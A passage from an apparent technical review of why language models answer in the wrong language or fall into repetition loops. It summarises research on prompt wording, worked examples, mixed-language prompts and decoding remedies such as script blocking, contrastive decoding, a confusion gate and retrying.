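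So the same data and a similar size don't determine the outcome. Something else about the trained network matters, and Vera Zúñiga doesn't claim to know what. The result can't be put down to architecture alone, because the models also differed in training schedule, data order and tokenizer, and GPT-Neo and Pythia are both transformers. The paper also notes that comparing finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training data.

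A more direct test of the data used a version of Pythia trained on a copy of The Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Its result was almost the same as the standard version's (43% against 46% for the 410-million-parameter model). However, the cleaned collection was smaller, so the model trained on much of it twice, which reintroduced repetition.

The comparison also weakens the high-inflow explanation. The tokens on which runs ended had high inflow, but so do most common tokens. Compared with tokens of similar frequency, their inflow was unusually high in only one of 13 models.

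These findings apply to a model that sees two tokens at a time. In related work by Vera Zúñiga, prepending just nine tokens changed how a model was classified, so the results may not carry over to loops in ordinary answers. The effects of the training data and the network are also less separate than the debate suggests. Vera Zúñiga cites Aoyama and Wilcox (2026), who found that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training data determines whether induction heads form.

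### Learning errors in reasoning models

By 2023, instruction-tuned models looped less than their predecessors, but the problem returned with reasoning models. These models learn to return to earlier steps because their training examples contain a lot of backtracking and checking.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. An answer counted as looping if some 30-token sequence occurred in it at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers. It was trained on the outputs of QwQ-32B, a larger model that looped in only 4%. A perfect copy of the larger model would loop just as rarely, so the researchers conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. The smaller model also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its answers compared with 13% on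 easy ones.

The paper describes how such errors could produce a loop. Suppose that the larger model takes the correct next step in a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The smaller model learns when to restate a fact, but it can't tell which of five possible steps is correct. The best it can do is to spread the 70% evenly:

| Action | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
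| The correct step | 70% | 14% |
| Each of the four wrong steps | 0% | 14% |
| Restating a fact | 30% | 30% |

Greedy decoding now always restates the fact, and will do so again whenever the same situation recurs. Three indistinguishable steps would be enough to cause this, since splitting 70% evenly among them leaves each with about 23%. A higher temperature lets the smaller model move on, but the correct step still has only a small chance of being chosen. This matches the finding that OpenThinker3's answers stayed longer than QwQ-32B's at high temperatures, even after most loops had disappeared.

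The researchers reproduced the effect by training small models to find paths through a simple graph, where the first move was hard to learn and returning to the start was easy. They also found loops when nothing was hard to learn. If several moves are about equally good, small errors make the model favour one, and the same errors recur whenever it faces a similar choice. Greedy decoding then picks the same move every time.

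The evidence for real models is more limited. In one test, QwQ-32B continued a failed attempt by OpenThinker3-1.5B from just before the loop and made substantial progress. This shows that the earlier text didn't make a loop inevitable, but it is only one example.

### Facts the model cannot recall

Doom looping, in which a model keeps correcting itself about the same fact, seems to have a different cause. Lazaridis and colleagues noticed it when they allowed the Gemma 4 models 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer. They had already edited the models to reduce ordinary loops, but in the two larger models the edits mostly replaced exact repetition with endless rewording. Some runs eventually repeated one short correction word for word.

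The researchers suspect that the model repeats itself because it lacks a precise fact, such as an episode title, and that suppressing repetition can't supply it. They say their experiments don't establish the cause. A direct test would be to put the missing title in the prompt and see whether the model stops repeating itself.

Learning errors could play a part here too. If ten titles seem equally plausible, each gets a low probability, and "let me start over" may be more likely than any of them. But copying can't be the main cause as long as the wording keeps changing.

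### Harmful and harmless repetition inside the model

Two studies from 2026 have conflicting results on whether repetition loops have a distinct pattern inside the model. If they do, developers could detect or suppress loops without affecting normal text.

*Qwen-Scope* collected loops that Qwen models had produced on their own. For each repeated token, it compared the model's sparse autoencoder features at the token's first and last occurrence and picked the features that had grown most. In Qwen3-8B, such a feature rose sharply when a loop began and stayed near zero in an answer without repetition. Strengthening these features made normal answers repetitive, and weakening them reduced loops, so they help cause repetition.

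The same features were also highly active during harmless repetition, when Qwen3-8B repeated a question on request or restated the options of a multiple-choice problem. The team had expected harmless repetition to involve different features. The features apparently represent repetition in general, so *Qwen-Scope* advises against training a model to suppress them. The team instead used them to generate bad examples for training.

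Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, compared what each layer added to the model's internal state at matching points of successive repetitions, mainly in models that accept images as well as text. The signs of a loop were strongest in layers 0 to 3. For harmless repetition and ordinary text, the strongest signal came in the middle layers.

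Replacing part of the internal state at the first layer with values from a normal run stopped 80% of the loops, while changing the same number of randomly chosen values stopped 40%. Inserting values from a looping run into a normal run disrupted the answer but didn't cause repetition, so the early signal isn't enough by itself to cause a loop.

Most of these loops came from images or prompts designed to trigger them. In the replacement test, the looping and normal runs differed only in the text added to cause the loop. The early signal may therefore partly reflect an unusual prompt. That would also explain why the two studies differ, since *Qwen-Scope* used spontaneous loops.

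Loops probably don't all have the same mechanism. Chen and Wang cite a 2025 paper by Mahaut and Franzon which argues that distinct mechanisms sustain repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues ranked the neurons in Gemma 4 E4B by their influence on a loop, then did the same for other loops on the same prompt. On average, the top-100 lists overlapped by only about 10%. This also suggests that the mechanisms differ, but the low overlap could also mean that the ranking method is unreliable.

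### Which explanations apply to translation?

The high-inflow account is the only explanation for how loops start that these studies tested directly on translation. Fu and colleagues trained a small English–German system on 160,000 sentence pairs and measured the share of words in its output that belonged to a repeated two-word sequence. Sentences with more high-inflow word pairs tended to be more repetitive. Merging such pairs reduced the share from 5.1% to 4.2% with almost no change in BLEU (35.2 to 35.0). More aggressive merging cut it to 2.2%, but BLEU fell to 33.5. The measure also counts legitimate repetition, so it doesn't show how many loops disappeared.

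In the same translation experiment, top-k and top-p sampling barely changed repetition compared with greedy decoding. Sampling from all words reduced the repetition share to 3.4%, but BLEU dropped to 22.2. In open-ended text, the share under greedy decoding was 92%. This supports Holtzman and colleagues' view that translation loops less because the source text limits what can come next.

The experiments on training data and reasoning errors used tasks other than translation, and Xu and colleagues tested open-ended writing and summarization. Self-reinforcement probably also occurs in translation, because it appeared when models were given only repeated sentences, in both English and Chinese. It is less certain what starts a loop when a large language model translates.

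## What can a better prompt fix?

A better prompt can prevent much of the wrong-language output caused by a model misinterpreting the request. It does little about repetition loops, which usually develop later from the model's own output.

### Common templates

A base model only continues text, so the wording of the prompt matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B six different templates for translating from English to Chinese. In the table, "[source]" stands for the English sentence:

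| Template | Wrong language, no example | Loops, one example |
|---|---|---|
| Given the following source text: [source], a good Chinese translation is: | 28.6% | 1.3% |
| English: [source]<br>Chinese: | 32.7% | 1.5% |
| English: [source] = Chinese: | 39.0% | 1.4% |
| If the original version says [source] then the Chinese version should say: | 56.0% | 1.3% |
| [source] translates into Chinese as: | 69.6% | 1.3% |
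| What is the Chinese translation of the sentence: [source]? | 99.0% | 1.6% |

The question template did worst by far. It is the only template that names Chinese before the sentence, so the prompt ends in English, and a base model may continue in English. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it can't account for the gap between the first and fifth templates, which both stop exactly where the Chinese should begin.

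Instruction-tuned models know what a request is, but they too respond differently to different templates. Schmidtová and colleagues tested five templates in 2025 on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, EuroLLM and TowerInstruct. Four came from systems entered in the 2024 round of the WMT translation competition, and the fifth was the bare pair of labels:

| Template | What happened |
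|---|---|
| Separate headings for the instruction, the input and the response | Helped GPT-4o-mini, but the other models tended to copy parts of it |
| A request for a very literal translation without explanations | Quality fell fairly steadily as the wording got worse |
| "Translate this from English to German:", then labelled lines | Realistic spelling mistakes had no clear effect |
| "Translate the following text from English to German.", then the source | Best for EuroLLM and Qwen2.5, but Gemini used the wrong language more often |
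| Labels only | Reasonable quality, but behind the best templates |

The best template for one model could be the worst for another, so advice about wording doesn't transfer reliably between models.

Wording also affects how much extra text a model adds to the translation. Qian and Scherrer compared three templates in 2026, one from earlier work and two that they wrote to get only the translation. One of their own consistently gave the cleanest output. Based on the error rates given earlier, about 3% of Gemma 3 27B's translations were clean with bare labels and about 97% with the best template. But in tests by Schmidtová and colleagues, Gemini often added alternative translations or a pronunciation guide, even though every template asked for the translation alone or strongly implied it.

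### Worked examples

For a base model, a few finished translations in the prompt help more than a change of wording. Wang and colleagues compared prompts with no example, one example and five. The loop columns start at one example because the team measured loops separately from wrong-language output:

| Direction | Wrong language, none → five | BLEU, none → one → five | Loops, one → five |
|---|---|---|---|
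| English to German | 45.2% → 3.6% | 12.6 → 25.0 → 25.4 | 1.41% → 1.62% |
| English to Chinese | 32.7% → 5.7% | 16.3 → 27.8 → 28.9 | 1.46% → 1.21% |
| Chinese to English | 4.9% → 2.4% | 17.1 → 18.9 → 19.3 | 0.35% → 0.30% |
| German to English | 2.2% → 0.5% | 35.3 → 36.5 → 37.1 | 0.18% → 0.18% |

Adding five examples to the prompt cut wrong-language output by 92% for English to German and by 83% for English to Chinese, and it doubled the German BLEU score. The first example accounted for about 97% of the BLEU gain for German and 91% for Chinese.

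The loop rate barely changed. For German it rose by 15% in relative terms, which is nine loops in 557 translations compared with about eight expected at the one-example rate. For English to Chinese, loops fell from an expected 30 to 25. Both changes could easily be due to chance.

It makes sense that examples affect the two errors so differently. Without an example, the model's training data makes English a likely continuation after the label "German:". An example puts German text after the same label, and the copying mechanism described in the previous section favours continuing that pattern. Examples also show translations ending after one sentence or passage, which might discourage loops, but once a loop has begun, the model's own recent text is a much stronger pattern than an example further back.

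Examples can also work without containing any text in the wanted language. Marchisio and colleagues deliberately wrote theirs in languages other than the one each test prompt called for. One example asks in English for advice on buying cheese, with the answer in French, and the test question that follows asks for an answer in Arabic. The table gives the share of answers with every line in the right language:

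| Model and prompt | Question in the target language | English request for another language |
|---|---|---|
| Command R base, plain prompt | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| Same, with "Q:" and "A:" labels | 85.3% | 20.9% |
| Same, with one example | 94.1% | 90.7% |
| Same, with five examples | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Command R, instruction-tuned | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| Same, with one example | 68.3% | 82.9% |

The base model could write all these languages, and one example answer in French was enough to get it to follow instructions such as "Reply in Arabic".

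The last row shows that one example can also do harm. It helped the instruction-tuned model follow English requests to answer in another language, but when the question was already in the target language, the pass rate fell from 99.5% to 5.5% for English and from 98.5% to 17% for Chinese. The French pass rate hardly changed. The researchers attributed this to the model's difficulty with examples in other languages. A single foreign-language example is ambiguous, because the model may take it to mean "answer in the language of the question" or "answer in this language". Examples in the target language, which Wang and colleagues used, avoid this problem.

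### Where to name the language

Marchisio and colleagues also tested where in an English prompt the language instruction should go. They made three versions of each prompt. One started with a separate sentence such as "Reply in French", one ended with such a sentence, and one included the language in the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

| Model | Part of the task | Separate, at the start | Separate, at the end |
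|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.7% | 93.0% | 95.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.3% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Command R | 69.0% | 86.7% | 85.1% |
| Command R with one example | 80.6% | 88.7% | 90.6% |

Every model did better when the prompt named the output language in a separate sentence than when the language was built into the task. Whether that sentence came first or last made little difference. The gap between the two approaches was large only for Command R, the weakest of the three models. Adding one example to the prompt narrowed the gap, even though none of the examples had the language built into the task. These figures probably cover only part of the benchmark, since Command R's overall pass rate of 68.1% is lower than any of its three results here.

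Shortening the prompt is less certain to help. The researchers sorted their complex prompts by length and found no clear pattern, and they blame complexity instead. Command R did worst on prompts of medium length. But GPT-4 passed on 89% of the short prompts, 73% of the medium ones and 72% of the long ones, which suggests that length may matter.

Newer models seem to follow a plain instruction about which language to use almost every time. When Oh and colleagues added explicit instructions such as "Respond in Korean" to their mixed-language prompts, all five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, had near-perfect pass rates. Their test checks only the main language of an answer, so it would not catch a stray foreign word.

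### Misspelt prompts

People make mistakes when they write to a chatbot in their second language or in a hurry. Schmidtová and colleagues put seven kinds of mistake into their first four prompt templates, including random typos, spelling errors typical of learners, phonetic spellings, simplified phrasing and casual shorthand. At the highest realistic level of error, a prompt might begin "Tranzlate dhiss from". The six models translated 500 passages each from Czech to Ukrainian, from English to German and from English to Chinese.

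As the mistakes became severe, the share of output in the target language fell for every model and every pair. German held up best. To compare the kinds of mistake, the researchers measured the correlation between translation quality and the prompt's similarity to the original. A correlation of 1 would mean that quality declines in step with the wording, and 0 that the two are unrelated:

| Kind of mistake | Average correlation |
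|---|---|
| Random typos | 0.77 |
| Phonetic spelling | 0.75 |
| Casual shorthand with spelling errors | 0.65 |
| Learners' spelling errors | 0.49 |
| Casual shorthand | 0.44 |
| Simplified phrasing | 0.18 |

These numbers measure how regular the decline is, not how large. Most realistic mistakes mattered less than the choice of template, and simplified phrasing sometimes helped. For learners' spelling errors, the correlation was −0.01 with the template that combines a short request and labelled lines, and 0.71 with the one that has headings. The researchers think short templates are safer because they contain less text to get wrong.

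When scores did fall, the translation itself had often changed little, but the models had added a preamble, repeated the source or tried to correct the prompt. They translated surprisingly often even when a person could not read the instruction, though in one such case Llama treated the prompt as a cipher and "decoded" it.

The study never altered the language names or the text to translate, so even the worst prompts still correctly named the target language, which is the most useful clue. It therefore can't show what happens when someone misspells the target language's name, which is probably a more dangerous mistake.

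### When nobody names the language

Most people don't tell a chatbot which language to use. This is harmless when the whole prompt is in one language and the model replies in that language. It causes problems when a prompt mixes two languages, as Oh and colleagues found with OLA, their January 2026 benchmark of mixed Korean–English prompts.

OLA has two parts. In the simple part, each prompt takes its sentence structure from one language and some of its nouns from the other. An example is an English question about the reason for warming up that uses the Korean words for "warm-up set" and "exercise". The expected answer is in English because English supplies the grammar. GPT-4o produced the 279 mainly Korean and 258 mainly English prompts in this part from ordinary questions.

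In the complex part, the instruction is in one language and the text it refers to is in the other. As in the earlier examples, a summary should be in the language of the instruction and a corrected draft in the language of the text. The instruction comes before the text in some of the 1,110 prompts and after it in others.

For more than 92% of the simple prompts, native speakers said they would reject an answer in the wrong language or at least name the language next time.

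The five models answered in the expected language for 60.9% to 85.8% of the simple prompts and 57.9% to 68.0% of the complex ones. The scores on complex prompts are poor, because always answering in the language of the instruction would be right about half the time. The same models did almost perfectly when the prompt named the language, so their difficulty was in inferring which language the user wanted.

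In most of the errors, the models answered in the other language when they should have used English. GPT-5.1 chose English for only 8.8% of mainly English questions that contained Chinese nouns, but it was almost always right when the languages were reversed. Mixed English and Indonesian prompts caused similar errors, so the problem can occur even when both languages use the same script.

The models seem to rely on superficial clues to choose a language. In mainly English prompts, the more Korean letters there were, the more likely the answer was to be in Korean. The language of the last word also mattered, whatever its role in the sentence, but the first word had no comparable effect. This suggests ending a mixed-language prompt in the language of the desired answer, but the researchers only observed the pattern and didn't test it by moving words around, so naming the language is safer.

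Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not solve the problem and often made the results worse. (Oh and colleagues had more success with further training, which a later section covers.)

### What a prompt can't fix

Naming the language doesn't help every model. Llama 3 70B answered Korean questions in English, and an explicit English instruction to write in Korean barely changed that. Only 0.8% of its answers to such requests were entirely in Korean, compared with 1.4% for Japanese and 4.3% for Chinese. Its base version answered nearly all the Korean prompts in Korean, so the problem wasn't simply that the model hadn't learned the language. Marchisio and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning that centred on English. They didn't try worked examples with Llama 3, so a stronger prompt might have done better.

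In other cases the model lacks the language. TowerInstruct's developers didn't build it for Czech or Ukrainian, and it often wrote in other languages when translating that pair, even when the prompt had no mistakes.

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude from the unreadable prompts that a model needs only very slight hints to recognise a task it can do. If a handful of sensible prompts fail, they argue, more rewording probably won't help. This advice fits the instruction-tuned models they tested, but it would have been bad for LLaMA2-7B, whose wrong-language rate fell from 99% to 29% with a different template. Worked examples are also worth trying before giving up on a base model.

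A model that interprets the request correctly can still fail at the last step, as Llama 3.1 8B often did when translating single words. A clearer instruction to write in Marathi would not teach it the Marathi words it lacks.

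## How can decoding keep the output in the right language?

The software that runs a model can steer the output language without retraining by adjusting the probabilities before it picks each token. Lowering the temperature removes some stray foreign words but rarely fixes an answer that is mostly in English. Filters and contrastive methods do more, but they need access to the model's probabilities, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. Those users can still check the finished text and ask again.

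### Lower temperatures and greedy choice

Marchisio and colleagues ran Command R on their benchmark at several temperatures, with top-p at 0.75. The first results column covers six languages with non-Latin scripts and leaves out answers that failed the line check:

| Temperature | No stray English words, question in the target language | Every line right, question in the target language | Every line right, English request for another language |
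|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 97.2% | 98.8% | 68.1% |
| 0.3 | 96.3% | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| 0.7 | 94.2% | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| 1.0 | 86.5% | 96.8% | 64.0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 cut the share of answers with stray English words from 13.5% to 3.7%. Chinese and Japanese improved most, since about a quarter of their answers had contained stray English words at 1.0. A stray word is often a less likely token drawn by sampling. At nine points where Command R switched from Chinese to English, top-p sampling had 3.6 tokens to choose from on average, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. Narrowing top-p from 0.75 to 0.1 raised the share of answers without stray English words only from 96.3% to 97.4%.

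The last column hardly changes. When the request was in English, about a third of the answers failed even with greedy decoding, presumably because English was already the most likely continuation. Greedy decoding also can't prevent many single-character errors, because the wrong-language token already ranked first at 57% of Qwen3-8B's confusion points. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Language Confusion Gate, found that greedy decoding lowered the share of the model's translations with Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. Removing every error caused by random sampling should have lowered the share to roughly 2.6%. Greedy decoding also changes the rest of the text, so it may have caused new errors.

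Marchisio and colleagues got mixed results from beam search. Increasing the beam size from one to ten raised the word-level pass rate from 97.8% to 99.0% when questions were in the target language, but lowered the line-level pass rate from 74.1% to 68.4% when English prompts requested an answer in another language. A fluent English answer can be more probable as a whole than the Korean answer the user wanted, and a wider beam is more likely to find it. The paper still recommends beam search over sampling for such requests, but its best score there comes from a beam size of one, which is greedy decoding. Greedy decoding scored only 68.1% in the temperature test, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some other way.

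### Blocking a script

A stricter rule sets the logit of every token in an unwanted script to minus infinity, which gives those tokens a probability of zero. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) block scripts rather than languages in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, because different languages share many tokens, while Unicode separates scripts cleanly.

Banning other scripts can block correct answers, which often need a second script for more than names and technical terms. For example, a ban on Latin letters makes it impossible to answer an Arabic request for a Python program, and a ban on Chinese characters prevents the model from quoting a Chinese poem when someone asks about it in English.

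Blocking language switches can also change the model's reasoning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages in its reasoning on 77% of Chinese mathematics problems. Restricting it to Chinese lowered its accuracy on a set of 500 problems by 5.6 percentage points. Some switches make the reasoning shorter and clearer, because an English word like "undefined" is a single token with one meaning in mathematics, while its Chinese equivalents take two tokens and can be ambiguous. But on fill-in questions from China's university entrance exam, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. The researchers also trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help, and using it to guide decoding raised accuracy by 2.92 percentage points.

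For other languages, the choice of script mattered even more. Wang, Lange and colleagues gave three reasoning models logic puzzles in six languages and restricted the script of the reasoning but not of the answer. On Hindi puzzles, accuracy was 44% to 115% higher (relative) when the models reasoned in Latin letters. In Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, reasoning in the native script always gave the lowest accuracy. So if only the final answer has to be in Hindi, it makes sense to apply the filter after the reasoning ends.

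A softer rule lowers the scores of unwanted tokens without excluding them. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on questions in Chinese, Arabic and Russian that came with documents in another language. Their method, Soft-Constrained Decoding, multiplies the logits of target-language tokens by 1.1 and those of other languages by 0.9. It doesn't adjust digits, punctuation or shared symbols, and it starts after five tokens.

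The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, with English documents. ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference answer, and all the prompts asked for the target language:

| Question language | ROUGE, prompt only | ROUGE, other languages blocked | ROUGE, soft penalty | Answers in the right language, prompt only → soft penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
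| Chinese | 0.182 | 0.155 | 0.306 | 68.4% → 90.6% |
| Arabic | 0.294 | 0.295 | 0.352 | 85.4% → 96.4% |
| Russian | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.422 | 80.2% → 95.4% |

Blocking other languages hurt the Chinese answers but not the Arabic or Russian ones. It shortened the reasoning in all three languages, in Chinese from an average of 104 tokens to 39. Translating wrong-language answers into the right language also helped, but less than the soft penalty did (0.263 for Chinese).

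The effect of multiplying logits depends on their size and sign, whereas softmax depends only on the differences between them. Suppose a Chinese token has a logit of 20 and an English one 21, so that the English token has a 73% chance. The rule changes the logits to 22 and 18.9, which gives the Chinese token a 96% chance. If the logits were 2 and 3, the English token would still have a 62% chance after the change. If they were −2 and −1, the rule would raise the English token's chance to 79%. The settings of 1.1 and 0.9 may therefore need adjusting for each model. Subtracting a fixed amount from the logits of unwanted tokens would avoid the problem.

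### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions for the real request with its predictions for a deliberately wrong one. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, use two kinds of wrong request. One replaces the source sentence with a random sentence from the same document. The other keeps the source sentence but asks for the wrong language, either English or the source language. A token that is just as likely under a wrong request may be a hallucination or in the wrong language.

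For each candidate token y, the method computes

d(y) = p(y | X, L) − 0.7 × p(y | X′, L) − 0.1 × Σ p(y | X, L′)

X is the real source and L the requested language. X′ is the random source, and the sum runs over the wrong languages L′. Every prediction also depends on the translation so far. A translation's score is the sum of −log d(y) over its tokens, and beam search looks for the translation with the lowest score.

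Here is an invented example for the first word of a translation from French to German. "Die" is correct, "The" would start an English translation, and "Das" would start a fluent German sentence that has nothing to do with the source:

| | Die | The | Das |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real request | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Random source, German requested | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Real source, English requested | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
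| Real source, French requested | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| d with the source contrast only | 0.230 | 0.305 | 0.040 |
| d with both contrasts | 0.228 | 0.213 | 0.038 |

"The" is the most likely word at first. Contrasting with a random source lowers the score of "Das", which the model would write for almost any input, but this increases the lead of "The". Only contrasting with a request for English lowers the score of "The".

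The language penalty is small at each step but compounds over many tokens. If a token is equally likely whether the request names German or English, d is 0.9 times its probability, before any source penalty. Over 20 such tokens the factor is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so an English translation has to be roughly eight times as probable as a German one to score higher.

Sennrich and colleagues tested the method on two dedicated translation systems, M2M-100 with 418 million parameters and SMaLL-100. They covered 57 directions, mostly between languages with little training data, such as Afrikaans to Zulu, with 1,012 sentences each. A translation counted as badly failed if its chrF score was below 10, and as oscillating if some four-word sequence repeated more than the source could justify:

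| | M2M-100 | SMaLL-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Badly failed translations | 7.3% → 1.2% | 5.6% → 1.8% |
| Oscillating translations | 9.3% → 0.7% | 5.9% → 1.5% |
| Output in English or the source language | 0.55% → 0.20% | 0.20% → 0.06% |
| Average chrF | 39.0 → 40.7 | 41.4 → 42.7 |
| BLEU, English to and from German and French | 37.2 → 36.1 | 38.7 → 37.6 |

Badly failed translations fell by 83% and 67%, and oscillating ones by 92% and 75%. Most of this gain has little to do with language choice, because fewer than 1% of the outputs were originally in English or the source language. Outputs in those languages fell by 63% and 68%. As in the toy example, the source contrast alone increased the number of English outputs, from 260 to 375 for M2M-100. Adding the language contrast reduced it to 88.

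The last row shows that BLEU scores fell by about a point for German and French, which had no badly failed translations to repair. The researchers barely tuned the weights and suggest adjusting or disabling the contrasts for each translation direction. The method also needs up to four predictions for every token instead of one.

There is much less evidence for large language models. Sennrich and colleagues tested only the language contrast, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat to translate from English into German and French. The contrasting prompt asked for a "translation" into English. Without the contrast, English output was very common even with greedy decoding, and a worked example didn't prevent it. The off-target rate generally fell as the language weight rose from 0.1 to 0.9, but translation quality peaked at a lower weight. For German, average BLEU rose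 from 26.7 to 27.0 at a weight of 0.5 and dropped to 25.0 at 0.9.

### The Language Confusion Gate

Zhang and colleagues released a gate in October 2025 that is designed to block a script only when it doesn't belong. The gate is a small network that runs beside the model and selects which groups of tokens to allow at each step.

The team first sorted the vocabulary into four groups. Qwen3's vocabulary has 27,658 Chinese or Japanese tokens, 94,666 Latin tokens, 10,355 symbols (including digits and punctuation) and 19,257 tokens from other scripts. Some tokens hold only part of a character, so the sorting program uses the first bytes to work out which characters they could become. If the script is still unclear, the program counts the token as a symbol.

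The two-layer gate takes the model's last internal state, from which the logits are also computed, and gives each group a score for whether the next token may come from it.

The researchers used the model's own predictions to label which groups the gate should allow at each step. They divided each logit by the length of the token's embedding to remove the advantage of tokens with long embeddings, then applied top-k and top-p and labelled a group as allowed if any of its tokens remained. They kept the model frozen and trained the gate on about 78,000 samples in over 200 languages, which took 12 hours on two GPUs for the largest model.

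During generation, the gate removes tokens from a disallowed group only if the sampling settings could otherwise pick one. Three further rules hold it back:

- It never blocks symbols or the "other scripts" group.
- It does nothing if its prediction clashes with the model's strong preferences. This is the case when no token from an allowed group is among the top 5 tokens (with p = 0.999) or the top 20 (with p = 0.95).
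- It always allows the group of the most recent token that wasn't a symbol.

These are the results on FLORES-NO-LATIN, where the human translations contain no Latin letters:

| Model | Chinese or Japanese characters | Latin letters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% → 0.0% | 4.4% → 0.4% | 13.2 → 13.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 0.1% | 12.1% → 2.0% | 12.1 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% → 0.4% | 8.4% → 2.9% | 11.3 → 12.3 |
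| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.5% | 16.9 → 17.1 |

The paper describes the improvement as often tenfold. That holds for Qwen3-30B, but Latin letters fell by only about two thirds in Llama and by half in Gemma. Adjusting for embedding length helped. A gate trained without the adjustment left Latin letters in 6.2% of Qwen3-8B's translations, three times as many as a gate trained with it.

With the gate, accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test changed by less than one point in every model. Reasoning models mostly did slightly worse on programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew. The share solved at the first attempt fell from 80.6% to 79.4% for Qwen3-30B and by 0.8 points for Qwen3-8B, but rose by 0.3 points for GPT-OSS.

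The gate also blocks some legitimate English. It would have allowed 86.7% of the cases where annotators judged that Qwen3-8B had used English naturally in a translation, and blocked the rest. On sentences whose human translation contains Latin letters, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with such letters from 46% to 26%. The human share was 38%, but Claude Sonnet 4's was 23%, so many of these words are optional.

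The gate's main weakness is that it can't separate languages that share a script. It can keep a Chinese word out of a German sentence, but not an English one, and it can't distinguish Spanish from Portuguese or Japanese from Chinese. It also never blocks the "other scripts" group, so stray Russian in an Arabic answer would get through. Contrastive decoding isn't limited by script because it works by changing the requested language.

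The gate also learns from the model's own predictions, so if a model strongly favors English when answering a Korean question, the gate will probably learn to allow English there. The paper tests the gate on stray characters, not on entire answers in the wrong language, so the gate is best seen as a fix for stray characters in answers that are otherwise in the right language.

Choo and colleagues, who train models to avoid the error, object that such methods often need rules or changes specific to each model. Each model does need its own gate, because the gate reads that model's internal state. Training a gate takes hours, which is a modest burden for a company that runs a few models.

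### Checking the output and trying again

The remaining option is to check the finished text and replace it if it is bad. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg of Apple measured how well this works in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025). They translated 500,000 English news sentences into each of five languages with ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2. A detector that compares the meaning of source and translation flagged 2,997 outputs, 2,178 of them in Chinese.

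In the best version of the first repair tested, ALMA translated each flagged sentence 40 more times, sampling only from tokens with a probability of at least 2%. LaBSE, a model that compares meaning across languages, then picked the candidate closest to the source. The second repair translated the sentence with another system, NLLB, which has 3.3 billion parameters.

| Target language | Flagged outputs | Fixed by 40 retries | Fixed by NLLB |
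|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 99.5% | 100% |
| German | 47 | 100% | 100% |
| Icelandic | 384 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| Russian | 186 | 100% | 97.4% |
| Chinese | 2,178 | 99.4% | 86.9% |

Averaged over the five languages, retries fixed 99.6% of the flagged outputs and the fallback fixed 96.5%. The fallback fixed only about 90% of all flagged outputs, because most were Chinese, where it did worse. The quality of its translations also depends on the second system, and NLLB was the weaker translator here. The team counted an output as fixed if the detector no longer flagged it, and didn't have people check the repairs.

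These numbers don't carry over directly to wrong-language output. On a second set of sentences, between 58% and 86% of the flagged translations were repetitive, depending on the language. Like quality estimation, the detector and LaBSE compare meaning regardless of language, so they could accept or even prefer an untranslated English sentence. A retry system for wrong-language output therefore needs language identification to flag bad outputs and to discard bad candidates.

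Retries also work only if the model sometimes gets the language right. If each attempt independently fails 5% of the time, a single retry leaves about 0.25% of answers wrong. At Llama 3 70B's success rate of 0.8% on English requests for Korean, all 40 retries would fail about 73% of the time (0.992⁴⁰), so switching to another model would be better. Retrying with greedy decoding is pointless because it normally returns the same text.

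Tang and colleagues point out that a detector has to run on every translation, and that a user whose sentence fails has to wait for the repair. Retries add little extra generation when failures are rare. ALMA failed on about 0.13% of sentences, so 40 retries for each failure would add roughly 5% to the number of translations it generates. Tang and colleagues preferred to avoid the delay by using the repaired translations as training data.

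## How can decoding stop a loop?

A loop can end only if the sampler can still pick a token that breaks it. Top-p sampling often removes every such token. Penalties on repeated text can bring these tokens back, but simple penalties either fail to stop a strong loop or damage text that should repeat. The most reliable remedy so far is a penalty that grows with each exact copy, though its developers did not test it on translation.

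### When a loop can no longer end

Chen and Wang start from a loop that is already running. While the model stays in it, the text so far fixes the probability of each next token, so the chance that the loop survives is a product:

P(m more copies) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

Q₁ is the probability of completing the next copy, calculated as before but using the token probabilities after temperature, top-p and any penalty are applied.

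If a loop repeats a single token that has a probability of 0.95 at every step, pure sampling, which draws from all tokens at a temperature of 1, continues the loop for ten more steps with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and for a hundred more with a probability of about 0.006. Under top-p sampling at 0.9, the repeated token exceeds the threshold alone, so the sampler discards all other tokens and the loop is certain to continue.

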